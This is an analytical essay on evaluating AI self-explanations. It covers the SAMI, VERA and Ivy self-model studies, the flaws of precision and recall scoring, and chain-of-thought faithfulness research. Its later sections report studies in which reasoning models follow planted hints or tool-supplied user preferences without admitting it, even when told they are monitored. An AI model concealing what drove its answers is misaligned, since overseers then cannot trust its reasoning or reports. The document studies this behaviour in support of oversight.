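The Ask-TMK developer adapted the 66 questions to VERA, so "What kind of data does SAMI learn from?" became "What kind of data does VERA learn from?" The same developer then rated every answer as High, Medium or Low on three measures. Sushri and colleagues define a High rating as follows:

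| Measure | What it covers | What earns a High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of the relevant information that the answer includes | The answer captures most of the relevant information |
| Precision | The share of the answer that directly addresses the question | The answer is highly focused and relevant |
| Accuracy | Whether the information is factually correct | The answer is "mostly correct and verifiable" |

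All 66 answers got High for recall and accuracy, and 65 got High for precision.

These definitions are looser than their names suggest. Precision mainly measures relevance to the question, with some allowance for inaccuracies at the lower ratings, so a relevant answer can still contain a false statement. The accuracy rating is supposed to account for false statements, but an answer only has to be mostly correct to be rated High. A score of 66 out of 66 therefore allows errors in any number of answers, as long as the developer considered each error minor.

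The one Medium rating for precision went to an answer about how to use VERA's output. Sushri and colleagues explain that the answer was accurate but "not maximally helpful". Because that criticism is about usefulness, it suggests that the developer was rating a general impression of quality as much as the three separate measures.

Some of the High ratings are also hard to interpret. One of the questions was "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" As Sushri and colleagues describe it, Ask-TMK receives only the question and searches only the self-model, which contains nothing about any learner's simulation. It could explain what generally determines a simulation's output, but it had no data to show whether this learner's rabbits died out because of too many foxes or too little grass. The answer got High for recall, so the developer must have been looking for a general explanation.

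A second research scientist reviewed some of the early ratings, and the team recorded the reasons for any disagreements, but Sushri and colleagues don't say how many disagreements there were. They warn that the developers' familiarity with the system may have biased both the questions and the ratings. At the time, nobody had used Ask-TMK in a class.

### Why 74% and 100% can't be compared

VERA had the better percentage, but this doesn't establish that it explains itself better than SAMI, because almost everything differed between the two studies.

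The studies differ most in their rating scales. SAMI's developers called an answer correct only if they found no incorrect information in it. They rated SAMI's answer about its limitations only partially correct because it was right about opting in but wrong about specialisations. VERA's developer could have called the same answer mostly correct and given it a High. If all eight of SAMI's partially correct answers moved up in this way, its score would rise from 74% to 86%.

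The raters were different people too, and a strict rater can rate the same answer lower than a generous one would, even on the same scale. The developer also adapted the questions, and a question about what a match is may be harder or easier than its replacement about a simulation.

The remaining difference is between the systems themselves, and VERA may have had a real advantage. Its self-model lists the output of each task, which SAMI's did not, so VERA should have done better on questions about outputs, where SAMI made most of its mistakes. Measuring how much better would require the same people to rate both sets of answers on the same scale.

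### How much 66 questions can show

Even if every rating was right, 66 questions are only a sample of what people could ask. Another 66 would probably have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a proportion p from n questions, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

Centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

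Margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. SAMI gave 49 correct answers out of 66, so p is 0.742, the centre is 0.729 and the margin is 0.103. Its underlying rate of correct answers could therefore be from about 63% to 83%. For answers that were both correct and complete (37 of 66), the range is about 44% to 67%.

VERA's perfect accuracy score needs a different calculation. If a fraction f of all possible answers would fail to get a High rating, the chance of seeing no failures in 66 answers is (1 − f)⁶⁶. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 4.5%, so a system that failed on one question in 22 would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of questions also gives about 4.5%.

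Both calculations assume a random sample of the questions users would ask, but developers chose these from published banks, and the students in the class trial asked quite different things. Many of the questions also overlap, so they add little new information. If SAMI can answer whether it uses location in matchmaking, for example, it can probably answer whether it uses hobbies. If the 66 questions gave only as much information as 40 unrelated ones (the true figure is unknown), SAMI's range would widen to about 59% to 85%, and VERA's possible failure rate would rise to over 7%. No formula can correct for questions that are easier than the ones real users ask, or for a rater who missed some errors.

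### SAMI's self-explanation in 2025 and 2026

The version of SAMI that can answer questions about particular matches comes from a paper by Preston de Miranda and colleagues in the collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). This version still uses the older method for general questions. For a question about a particular case, a program first replaces any names with placeholders, and GPT-4o-mini sorts the question by the kind of information requested, such as the student's own details or a match with someone else. SAMI then searches its database for an answer.

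The team tested this version with 25 questions, 18 adapted from a question bank and seven new, and judged every answer correct and complete. A complete answer had to give all the reasons for a match, not just one. The database held posts by members of the research team instead of a real class, so it was probably smaller and tidier than those SAMI normally uses. By the same calculation as for VERA, a perfect score on 25 questions is compatible with a failure rate of about 11%.

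The new version finds what two students have in common, but it doesn't use a record of how the matchmaking program chose them. If two students share a city and a hobby, but the program matched them only because of the city, SAMI might give both as reasons. Preston de Miranda and colleagues also want SAMI to answer questions such as whether a student's match would have been different if their post had mentioned reading. To answer that reliably, SAMI would have to rerun the matchmaking with the altered post, but their method doesn't include that step.

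In 2026, the developers began using the self-model to correct errors as well as explain them. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, sorted 32 problems reported during SAMI's use in classes. Most of the unsolved ones arose when the language model extracted facts from students' posts and invented, missed or misunderstood some of them. When a student complains, the new version searches the self-model for the task most likely to have caused the problem, identifies the type of error, and looks up a function that can fix it. It then updates the database and explains to the student what it did, as in the example of the student born in Seoul.

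The researchers tested SAMI by inserting errors into real student data and writing short complaints such as "I don't live in New York." They also included cases in which nothing was wrong but the student's circumstances had changed. For each of 20 cases, they gave one point for identifying the right task and type of error, one for correcting the database and one for a correct and complete explanation. SAMI identified the problem in 15 cases, corrected the database in 18 and got the point for its explanation in all 20.

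The perfect score for explanations is puzzling because they are supposed to tell the student where the error came from and what SAMI did about it, and in five cases SAMI had misidentified the task or the type of error. In two of those five, it also failed to correct the database as intended. Kim and colleagues scored each stage separately, so an explanation could get its point after an earlier stage had failed. The explanations may have accurately described a mistaken repair, which would make them faithful but leave the student with the wrong idea of what had gone wrong. Or the raters may have checked only whether the explanation matched the change the student had asked for. The published scores don't show which happened.

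Most of the failures to identify the problem came from very brief complaints. In a preliminary test with more detailed complaints, SAMI succeeded in all 20 cases. Kim and colleagues planned to introduce the new version in spring 2026 in a course with over 500 students.

The *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from AI-ALOE, the research institute behind both projects, mentions a recent pilot of VERA's self-explanation outside the laboratory but gives no scores for it. The newsletter also summarises a series of studies on what people want from explanations. In everyday situations, many users preferred minimal explanations because they had little time or attention to spare, but they needed more detail later. SAMI's developers would have marked many of these minimal explanations incomplete.

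## What can high precision and recall not show?

Suppose SAMI scored 100% for both precision and recall on real students' questions. Its answers would contain everything on the reference list and nothing else. But the obvious source for that list is the self-model, which SAMI also uses to answer questions. If the list came from there, an error in the self-model would appear in both the list and the answers, and the scores would stay at 100%.

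### When the program changes but its description doesn't

In an invented case, SAMI's self-model describes SAMI as comparing students' locations, hobbies and courses, and matching any two who share at least one. A student asks how SAMI decides on a match, and SAMI gives exactly that answer.

Then a programmer notices that half the class lives in Atlanta, so location produces far too many matches. She removes location from the comparison and makes SAMI match only students who share both a hobby and a course, but nobody updates the self-model.

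| Statement in SAMI's answer | On the reference list | True before the change | True after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMI compares locations | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAMI compares hobbies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAMI compares courses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing any one of these is enough for a match | Yes | Yes | No |

SAMI's answer still has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/4, although half of it is now false. A correct answer would score worse. If the answer were that SAMI compares hobbies, compares courses and requires a match on both, precision would be 2/3 and recall 2/4, because the new rule isn't on the list and two of the old statements are missing from the answer.

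SAMI's raters had some protection against this because they knew the program and could mark an answer wrong even if it agreed with the self-model. An automatic scorer using a list taken from the self-model would not have that protection. Basappa and colleagues conclude that SAMI can explain itself correctly and completely, provided that the self-model is correct and complete. VERA's self-model came from software documentation, so any mistakes in the documentation could have carried over.

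Such mistakes are common. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) covers over 3,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In most of them, the documentation had at some point referred to code that no longer existed. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) found in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* that more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular projects had at least one such reference. These figures probably understate the problem, because the method detects only names that have disappeared from the code. It would miss the change to SAMI's matching rule if the programmer had kept the old names.

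*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) argued that a program must generate its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. Nobody can guarantee that text a programmer wrote in advance, such as SAMI's self-model, will stay accurate as the program changes.

Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that translating a program's code into English can show a user what the program does, but usually not why that is reasonable. Programmers need the reasons only while writing the program, so the reasons don't appear in the code, but a hand-written self-model can include them.

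### Finding the right passage and using it

A system can also retrieve the right passage and then write its answer from something else. The best evidence from Georgia Tech comes from Ivy, a coach for students on an online AI course. Ivy doesn't explain itself but the skills the course teaches, such as how a robot should plan to paint a ceiling and the ladder it needs to reach the ceiling (the ladder has to come last). But it works much like SAMI and VERA, using a TMK model of each skill, a similarity search and a language model, so it probably shares some of their weaknesses.

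Ivy retrieves one to four passages, depending on how much detail the question seems to need. It drafts an answer from the best match, revises the draft with each of the others, and then shortens the result. In *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI*, Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues (2025) had Ivy log all these steps. They asked 30 questions five times each, producing 150 logged answers. Six questions were deliberately irrelevant, such as how to make a quesadilla, and Ivy rejected them every time. Two language models then judged how Ivy had used its files.

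| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Relevant questions for which Ivy used the right TMK files | 90% |
| Content of the draft that came directly from the files | 83% |
| Content of the draft that survived into the final answer | 72% |

Even with the right files, about a sixth of the draft came from elsewhere, though most of this was logical elaboration, not factual error. The 28% loss at the last step isn't necessarily a fault either, since that step is meant to remove repetition. For the painting question, it cut the draft roughly in half and kept the main points, including the order of painting. But the percentage would be the same if it had cut a condition the student needed to know.

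The 83% also suggests more than the study could establish. The judge looked for content in the draft that matched the files, but a match doesn't prove that the language model used the files. Ivy's topics are in many textbooks, so the model could have written much of the same material from its training. The researchers audited a random sample of the judgements but don't report the result.

A language model could easily guess that a program that introduces students to each other compares their hobbies. The guess would score well today, but it wouldn't change when the developers updated the self-model.

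*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem in systems that cite their sources. It distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model relied on. It reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A model may write an answer it already knows and then attach whichever passage seems to fit.

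Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small open model, which answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman TV episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

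Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. None of these citations moved without the added words. The test may be a little harsh, because the added words make the wrong passage look somewhat connected to the answer. Other teams had trained three versions of the model further by rewarding correct answers, and these versions did no better overall, which suggests that getting the answer right and identifying its source are largely separate skills.

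### When the reference list is incomplete

Scores can be too harsh as well as too generous. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, studied explanations of why an answer to a school science question is correct. These explain science rather than how a system works, but the scoring is similar. Each question came with one reference explanation of about six short facts on average.

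The answer to one question, about what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, is soil erosion. The reference explanation consists of four facts: trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation was instead that tree roots decrease erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This is a good explanation, but it shares no facts with the reference, so under automatic scoring none of it counted as relevant and it was rated incomplete.

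To see how much the references left out, the researchers had three experienced science teachers rate about 126,000 fact-question pairs. The teachers found 80,600 relevant facts that weren't in the reference explanations, or about 18 more per question. The researchers then compared automatic scores with expert judgement for three models on 50 questions. Relevance, which corresponds to precision, is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. Completeness is the share of explanations that were judged complete.

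| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, expert | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out facts (T5-UnifiedQA) | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| Ranks facts and takes the top eight (TFR-BERT) | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Fills in templates (CoSaTa) | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

Jansen and colleagues summarise the result as an underestimate of up to 36 percentage points, so the best model's real completeness was double its automatic score. The automatic relevance scores were too low by up to 29 points, even though they used the teachers' ratings. The scoring also made the template model look twice as good at completeness as the model that writes out facts, but the experts rated them equal.

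The expert figures are open to some doubt because one of the researchers made the initial judgements of completeness. But a science teacher agreed with 89% of those judgements, and the gaps in the table are much too large for the disagreements to explain.

Ivy's developers had a milder version of this problem when they compared its answers with ones they had written. The similarity scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, and the low scores were mostly for answers in which Ivy had added an example, though a student might well have preferred those answers.

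An incomplete list can also make a score too high. SAMI's developers rated its answer about its limitations complete, which implies that the requirement to opt in was the only limitation on their list. But Kim and colleagues later documented that SAMI also makes mistakes when it extracts facts from students' posts. If that limitation had been on the list, the answer's recall would have been 1/2 instead of 1.

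A short list lowers precision when the answer includes true statements that aren't on the list, and inflates recall when the answer and the list omit the same facts. Neither effect is likely to matter much for a yes-or-no question, such as whether SAMI uses location. They matter more for questions about how or why something works, because people can give good answers at several levels of detail.

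### Nine factors out of ten

Precision and recall, in their basic forms, also give every statement the same weight. Imagine a different version of SAMI that scores each possible match on ten factors. Nine of them, such as a shared hobby or home town, add 1 point each, and the tenth, a shared course, adds 20. Two students who share a course will always score higher than two who don't, even if the second pair share all nine other factors.

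A student asks what the program considers, and its answer correctly names the nine minor factors but omits the major one, the course. Precision is 9/9, recall is 9/10 and F1 is 0.95. The student spends an evening rewriting the hobbies in her introduction post, but her best matches stay much the same. An answer naming only the course would have been far more useful to her, but its recall would have been 1/10 and its F1 0.18.

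Weighting each factor by its points reverses the ranking of the two answers. The total is 29 points, so the answer with nine factors has a weighted recall of 9/29, or 31%, and the answer with one factor has 20/29, or 69%.

Jansen and colleagues accounted for importance differently, by having teachers rate each fact as core, important, extra detail or irrelevant. For a question about acid rain, the fact that emitting sulphur dioxide causes acid rain was core, while the fact that coal is a fossil fuel was extra detail. An explanation passed the automatic test of completeness only if it included every core or important fact in the reference. Explanations from the best of the three models contained 59% of the reference facts on average, but only 36% of them passed. The answer that omitted the shared course would fail this test.

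Deciding what is important is difficult, and somebody has to do it. Two teachers rating the same fact agreed only 61% of the time, although most of their disagreements were by a single step. In the imaginary version of SAMI, anyone can look up the list of weights in the code, but a large language model has no such list.

### Why did this happen?

The self-models of SAMI and VERA contain no record of individual cases, so they can't provide the reason for one particular output.

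VERA's near-perfect ratings don't reveal this gap, although Sushri and colleagues describe nine of the 66 questions as being about specific outputs from simulations.

One learner might ask VERA why the rabbits in a simulation died out, and another might ask why they overran the island. VERA will give both learners much the same general answer. That answer may be accurate and deserve a high score against a list of general statements, but it doesn't explain either learner's result.

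Scoring may even discourage the language model from giving a better reply, which is that it has no information about this simulation. SAMI's developers marked a similar admission incorrect.

Sushri and colleagues wanted VERA to explain individual results. One of their hypotheses was that an agent could build a record of its reasoning in a given case and use it to explain the result. The system they tested doesn't do this, so the ratings can't support the hypothesis. For SAMI, Basappa and colleagues suggest storing, for each case, the facts extracted from students' posts and a trace of how the program reached its decision. Moore and Paris had already included a history of the program's run among the things an explainer needs.

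A better language model can't supply what Ivy's TMK models leave out. By June 2026, Ivy was using GPT-5 nano, but its TMK models still described only the correct way to perform a skill (Jin, Dass and Goel, 2026, *From Explanation to Diagnosis*). When a student got a quiz question wrong, Ivy tended to repeat the correct procedure without addressing the student's mistake. Raters gave its feedback an average of 1.42 out of 2 for accuracy, but only 0.47 for offering the student a clear next step.

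### Would anyone with the manual do as well?

Sushri and colleagues call VERA's self-model a theory of its own mind, and Basappa and colleagues write that SAMI introspects on its reasoning. A high score doesn't support either description, because a stranger who spent an hour reading SAMI's self-model, or another language model given the same files, could answer the same 66 questions about as well.

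High precision and recall do not show that a system has knowledge of itself. Ivy runs the same kind of process on descriptions of planning and classification, and its ability to explain how to paint a ladder is not evidence that it knows itself. If someone swapped SAMI's files for VERA's and changed the name in the prompts, SAMI would presumably describe itself as a tool for building ecosystems. To show self-knowledge, researchers would need questions that the system can answer better than an outsider who has the same documents.

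But most users have no reason to care whether a system's answers about itself come from introspection or from a manual. A student who asks whether SAMI reads her private messages just wants a true answer.

I think this reply is right for questions about a system's fixed design.

If somebody has verified the self-model, the user needs an answer that agrees with it, because high precision then means that the answer is true and high recall means that it leaves little out. This argument depends entirely on the verification, and it doesn't help with questions about one particular output.

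### Checking a self-model against the program

A self-model's format is the easiest thing to check, but a correct format establishes very little. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (Dass, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 to draft 24 TMK models, mostly from lecture transcripts. All 24 passed the format checks, but on average only 45% of the tasks in the drafts had a method attached, compared with 95% after experts revised them. The experts added missing steps and tightened conditions that failed in unusual cases, which took about two hours per model for the five models the researchers timed. They checked the models against lessons, whereas a self-model has to match a program.

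One way to compare a description with a program is to turn the description into tests. *CASCADE* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to write small tests of what the code should do, based on its documentation. If the code fails a test, either the documentation or the test may be wrong. The tool therefore also writes new code from the documentation and reports a mismatch only if the existing code fails the test and the new code passes it.

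According to the self-model in the invented case, one shared hobby is enough for a match. A test could create two students who have only one hobby in common and run the matchmaking. SAMI would match them before the programmer's change but not after it, so the test would then fail and reveal the outdated statement. The developers would still have to decide whether to correct the self-model or the code, since a mismatch shows only that one of them is wrong. *DocPrism* (2025) describes a tool that could help by picking out the conflicting fragments and explaining the conflict.

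Tan and colleagues built a tool that scans a project's documentation whenever a programmer submits a code change. If SAMI's developers ran their tests at the same point, they could catch an outdated self-model before any student saw the new version.

Logs provide a different check because they record what the system did when people used it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, covers methods for using logs to find abnormal behaviour and diagnose failures. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) combines the logs of many runs into a diagram of the steps a system takes. In one example, a coordinating program sends a request for access to one of two checkers, then takes back control to make the final decision. This diagram would reveal an error in a self-model in which the first checker passes its result straight to the second. But logs can't confirm a step that never occurred during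 recording, so a rule for rare cases might go unchecked for months.

A more ambitious solution is to connect the description to the running program, so that a change in one automatically updates the other. *mRUBiS* (2018) calls this a causal connection and warns that it takes a lot of work to build, because the description is much less detailed than the software and developers have to keep the two consistent without slowing the system down. For a program as small as SAMI, rerunning tests after each change would probably take less work. Neither approach can verify a statement about why SAMI exists or who is responsible for it, so a person has to check those.

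## Does the explanation name what changed the answer?

In the example of Maria's loan, engineers found the real reasons for the refusal by rerunning her application with one change at a time. Researchers test large language models in much the same way. They deliberately change the input, which is called an intervention, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the method also works on models that a company lets people use but not inspect.

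### Removing the words the model called important

If a model couldn't have reached its answer without certain words, deleting them should leave it unable to answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tried this on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. The largest of their four tasks was to label 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. Two others were sets of 1,000 and 600 reading questions, and the last had 277 pairs of texts, where the model decides whether one follows from the other. The test has four steps:

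1. The model classifies a text.
2. In a separate chat, it lists the words without which nobody could determine the answer.
3. A program replaces those words with a marker showing that something is missing.
4. In a third chat, the model classifies the altered text, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The chats are separate so that the request for an explanation can't influence the final answer.

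One review called a film about Ned Kelly awful and the worst its writer had seen in a long time, and complained about the setting and the hero's accent. Llama 2 70B labelled it negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as the essential words. It still labelled the review negative after both words were removed, so the explanation failed on recall. The two words may well have influenced the answer, but the complaints about the setting and accent were enough without them. The model did worse when it had to black out the important words itself, removing "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but leaving "awful" and "worst".

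Results depended on both the model and the task. Llama 2 70B's word lists were faithful for the pairs of texts and for the simpler reading questions, but not for the other two tasks. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model.

A model can pass this test by listing too much, because the test rewards high recall and doesn't penalize low precision. A model that blacked out the whole text would pass every time, though Madsen and colleagues never saw one do that. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, found that models with no limit on length listed 80% of the words in short film reviews, whereas people had marked about 30%.

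*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the test that is harder to cheat. It masks a fifth of the text at a time, starting with the words ranked most important in the model's explanation, then repeats this starting with the least important. If the explanation is accurate, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second. Listing too many words delays the change in the first run, and leaving out an important word makes it happen earlier in the second.

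But a model may not need any self-knowledge to pass this test. Brandl and Eberle limited the number of words and compared the models' choices with human annotators' choices. Masking either set lowered the model's probability of giving the right answer by about the same amount. The annotators marked what mattered in the text and knew nothing about the models, so a model could do equally well by knowing which words usually matter in a film review.

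### Asking for an edit that would flip the answer

Another approach is to ask the model for an edited input that would change its answer, then submit that version and see whether the answer changes. In an example from the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, Llama 3 8B labeled a review negative. The review mentioned hints of a very entertaining film but regretted that they were only hints. The researchers asked for a version that would flip the label with as few changes as possible, and the model rewrote the ending to say that these were more than just hints.

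A model's explanation often doesn't name what changed the answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks and found that when a model is asked for an edit that would change its answer, the edit doesn't necessarily do so. They therefore generate several edits with more randomness than usual, try each one, and keep one that works. If each edit independently had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five would work is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Generating and testing edits this way was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to an answer.

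The user then gets an edit that somebody has checked, which is more than most explanations offer. But much of the success comes from the checking, and another model could have drafted the edits. Success after several attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model understands its own decisions.

The edit also has to be small. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B to make the Ned Kelly review positive with as few edits as possible, and it rewrote nearly everything, ending with a recommendation to see the film. The new review got a positive label and passed, but it doesn't show which complaint had mattered. In another example, the model rejected an applicant for a senior software position, then changed the biology degree on the CV to one in computer science. It accepted the applicant with that change, so the applicant can learn that the degree affected the decision.

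In their tests, edits from Llama 2 and Mistral worked consistently only for film reviews, and Falcon's edits worked poorly throughout. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same checks to word lists, blacked-out texts and edits to study whether training can make such explanations more faithful.

### Planting a hint

These tests work only for explanations in a fixed form, such as a word list. To test explanations in ordinary prose, researchers can add something to a question that might influence the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions with added features, such as a suggested answer. The suggestions swayed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their explanations.

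Most later studies test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought isn't an explanation that somebody asked for afterwards, but people who oversee these models read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
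3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a second language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched answers

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint. It makes them open-ended because a model choosing among four options could pick the hinted answer by chance.

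In 2025, Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation acknowledged this 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and repeats the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, giving each model 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting one kind that reordered the options without adding text. The explanations acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

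DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of an admission, and that the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge can make a very large difference. Young scored the same answers twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a program that searched for phrases that signal an admission and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

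| Hint | Switched answers | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

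The phrase search counted any phrase like "the professor believes" as an admission, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. This difference probably explains most of the 43-point gap for the professor's opinion, because a model can mention the professor, dismiss the opinion, and still give the professor's answer.

Users may never see the model acknowledge the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets this as the models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask for reasons.

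In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a line of reasoning into a model's chain of thought that led it to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked it why the item was missing. They did this 30,000 times and counted a reply as honest only if the model gave the inserted reasoning as its own reason. Models generally did not do so.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to how people now use AI agents. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, 5,000 prompts with clues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue reveals the user's politics. The clues were either plain summaries or raw material such as emails, and they appeared in the user's message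 or in the result of a tool the model had apparently called. The researchers also required the chain of thought to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just mention the clue.

Every model stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between tool and message was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Across all answers to prompts with clues, every model was also more likely to follow the preference without stating the decision when the clue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. A high admission rate for clues in the user's message may therefore be poor evidence that an agent will admit to following clues it finds in someone's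 inbox.

### What an admission rate leaves out

An admission rate is recall for one known cause. When the hint has changed the answer, the reference list contains only the hint, and the explanation either includes it or doesn't. The rate doesn't measure precision, because the test discards every case in which the hint had no effect, so a model that credited the hint every time would get a perfect score.

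To measure precision, researchers have to keep the discarded cases. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with hints.

| | Explanation credits the hint | Explanation doesn't credit the hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Hint didn't change the answer | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall is 60/100, or 60%, the figure a standard study would report. Precision is 60/150, or 40%, so most explanations that credit the hint do so wrongly. If every explanation credited the hint, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 10%.

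Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report both measures. They compared three early reasoning models with seven ordinary models, using seven kinds of cue. The headline result was that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. An appendix gives the precision:

| Model and cue | Recall | Precision | F1 |
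|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, professor's opinion | 59.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, professor's opinion | 68.2% | 24.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, black square beside an option | 35.0% | 88.4% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary model), professor's opinion | 6.5% | 100% | 12.2% |

Gemini had the best recall for the professor's opinion, but in about three-quarters of the cases where its explanation cited the opinion as an influence, the opinion hadn't changed the answer. The ordinary DeepSeek model's explanations rarely cited the opinion, but were correct whenever they did.

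Precision also depends on how often the hint changes the model's answer. The professor's opinion changed 6% of Gemini's answers and 14% of DeepSeek-R1's, so Gemini had fewer chances to credit the professor correctly. The published figures imply that Gemini falsely credited the professor in roughly 14% of the cases where the opinion did not change its answer, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-R1. If the opinion had changed Gemini's answers as often as DeepSeek-R1's, Gemini's precision would have been about 45%, which is still lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but by much less than in the table.

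Some of these "false" admissions may not be false. Suppose a model would have chosen B anyway, but the professor's support for B made it more confident. The opinion didn't change the answer, but it may still have been one of the model's reasons. Counting only changed answers excludes any reason the answer didn't depend on.

Answers can also switch for reasons other than the cue. When Chua and Evans added only "Please answer this question:" to the prompt, 1% to 4% of answers changed. This matters little for a cue that changes 20% of answers. But one cue, an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it, changed only 2.2% of Gemini's answers, compared with 1.4% for the neutral phrase. Gemini's explanations never cited that cue as an influence, but in many of those cases the cue may not have affected the answer.

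### Measuring the effect of every concept

A planted hint tests only one cause, chosen by the researchers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the effect of everything in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the new woman 70% of the time, although she had the age and skills of the applicant it had usually turned down before. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

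The full method has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question several times, replacing or removing one concept each time and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers calculate each concept's effect on the answers, and how often the explanations cite it.
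5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the citation rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to cite the concepts that matter least.

The effect of a concept is the average, over the altered versions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

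Divergence = Σ P(answer, altered question) × ln[P(answer, altered question) / P(answer, original question)]

The sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a model answers "undetermined" 90% of the time and "the rich man" 10% of the time, and removing a concept changes the probabilities to 50% each. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0.

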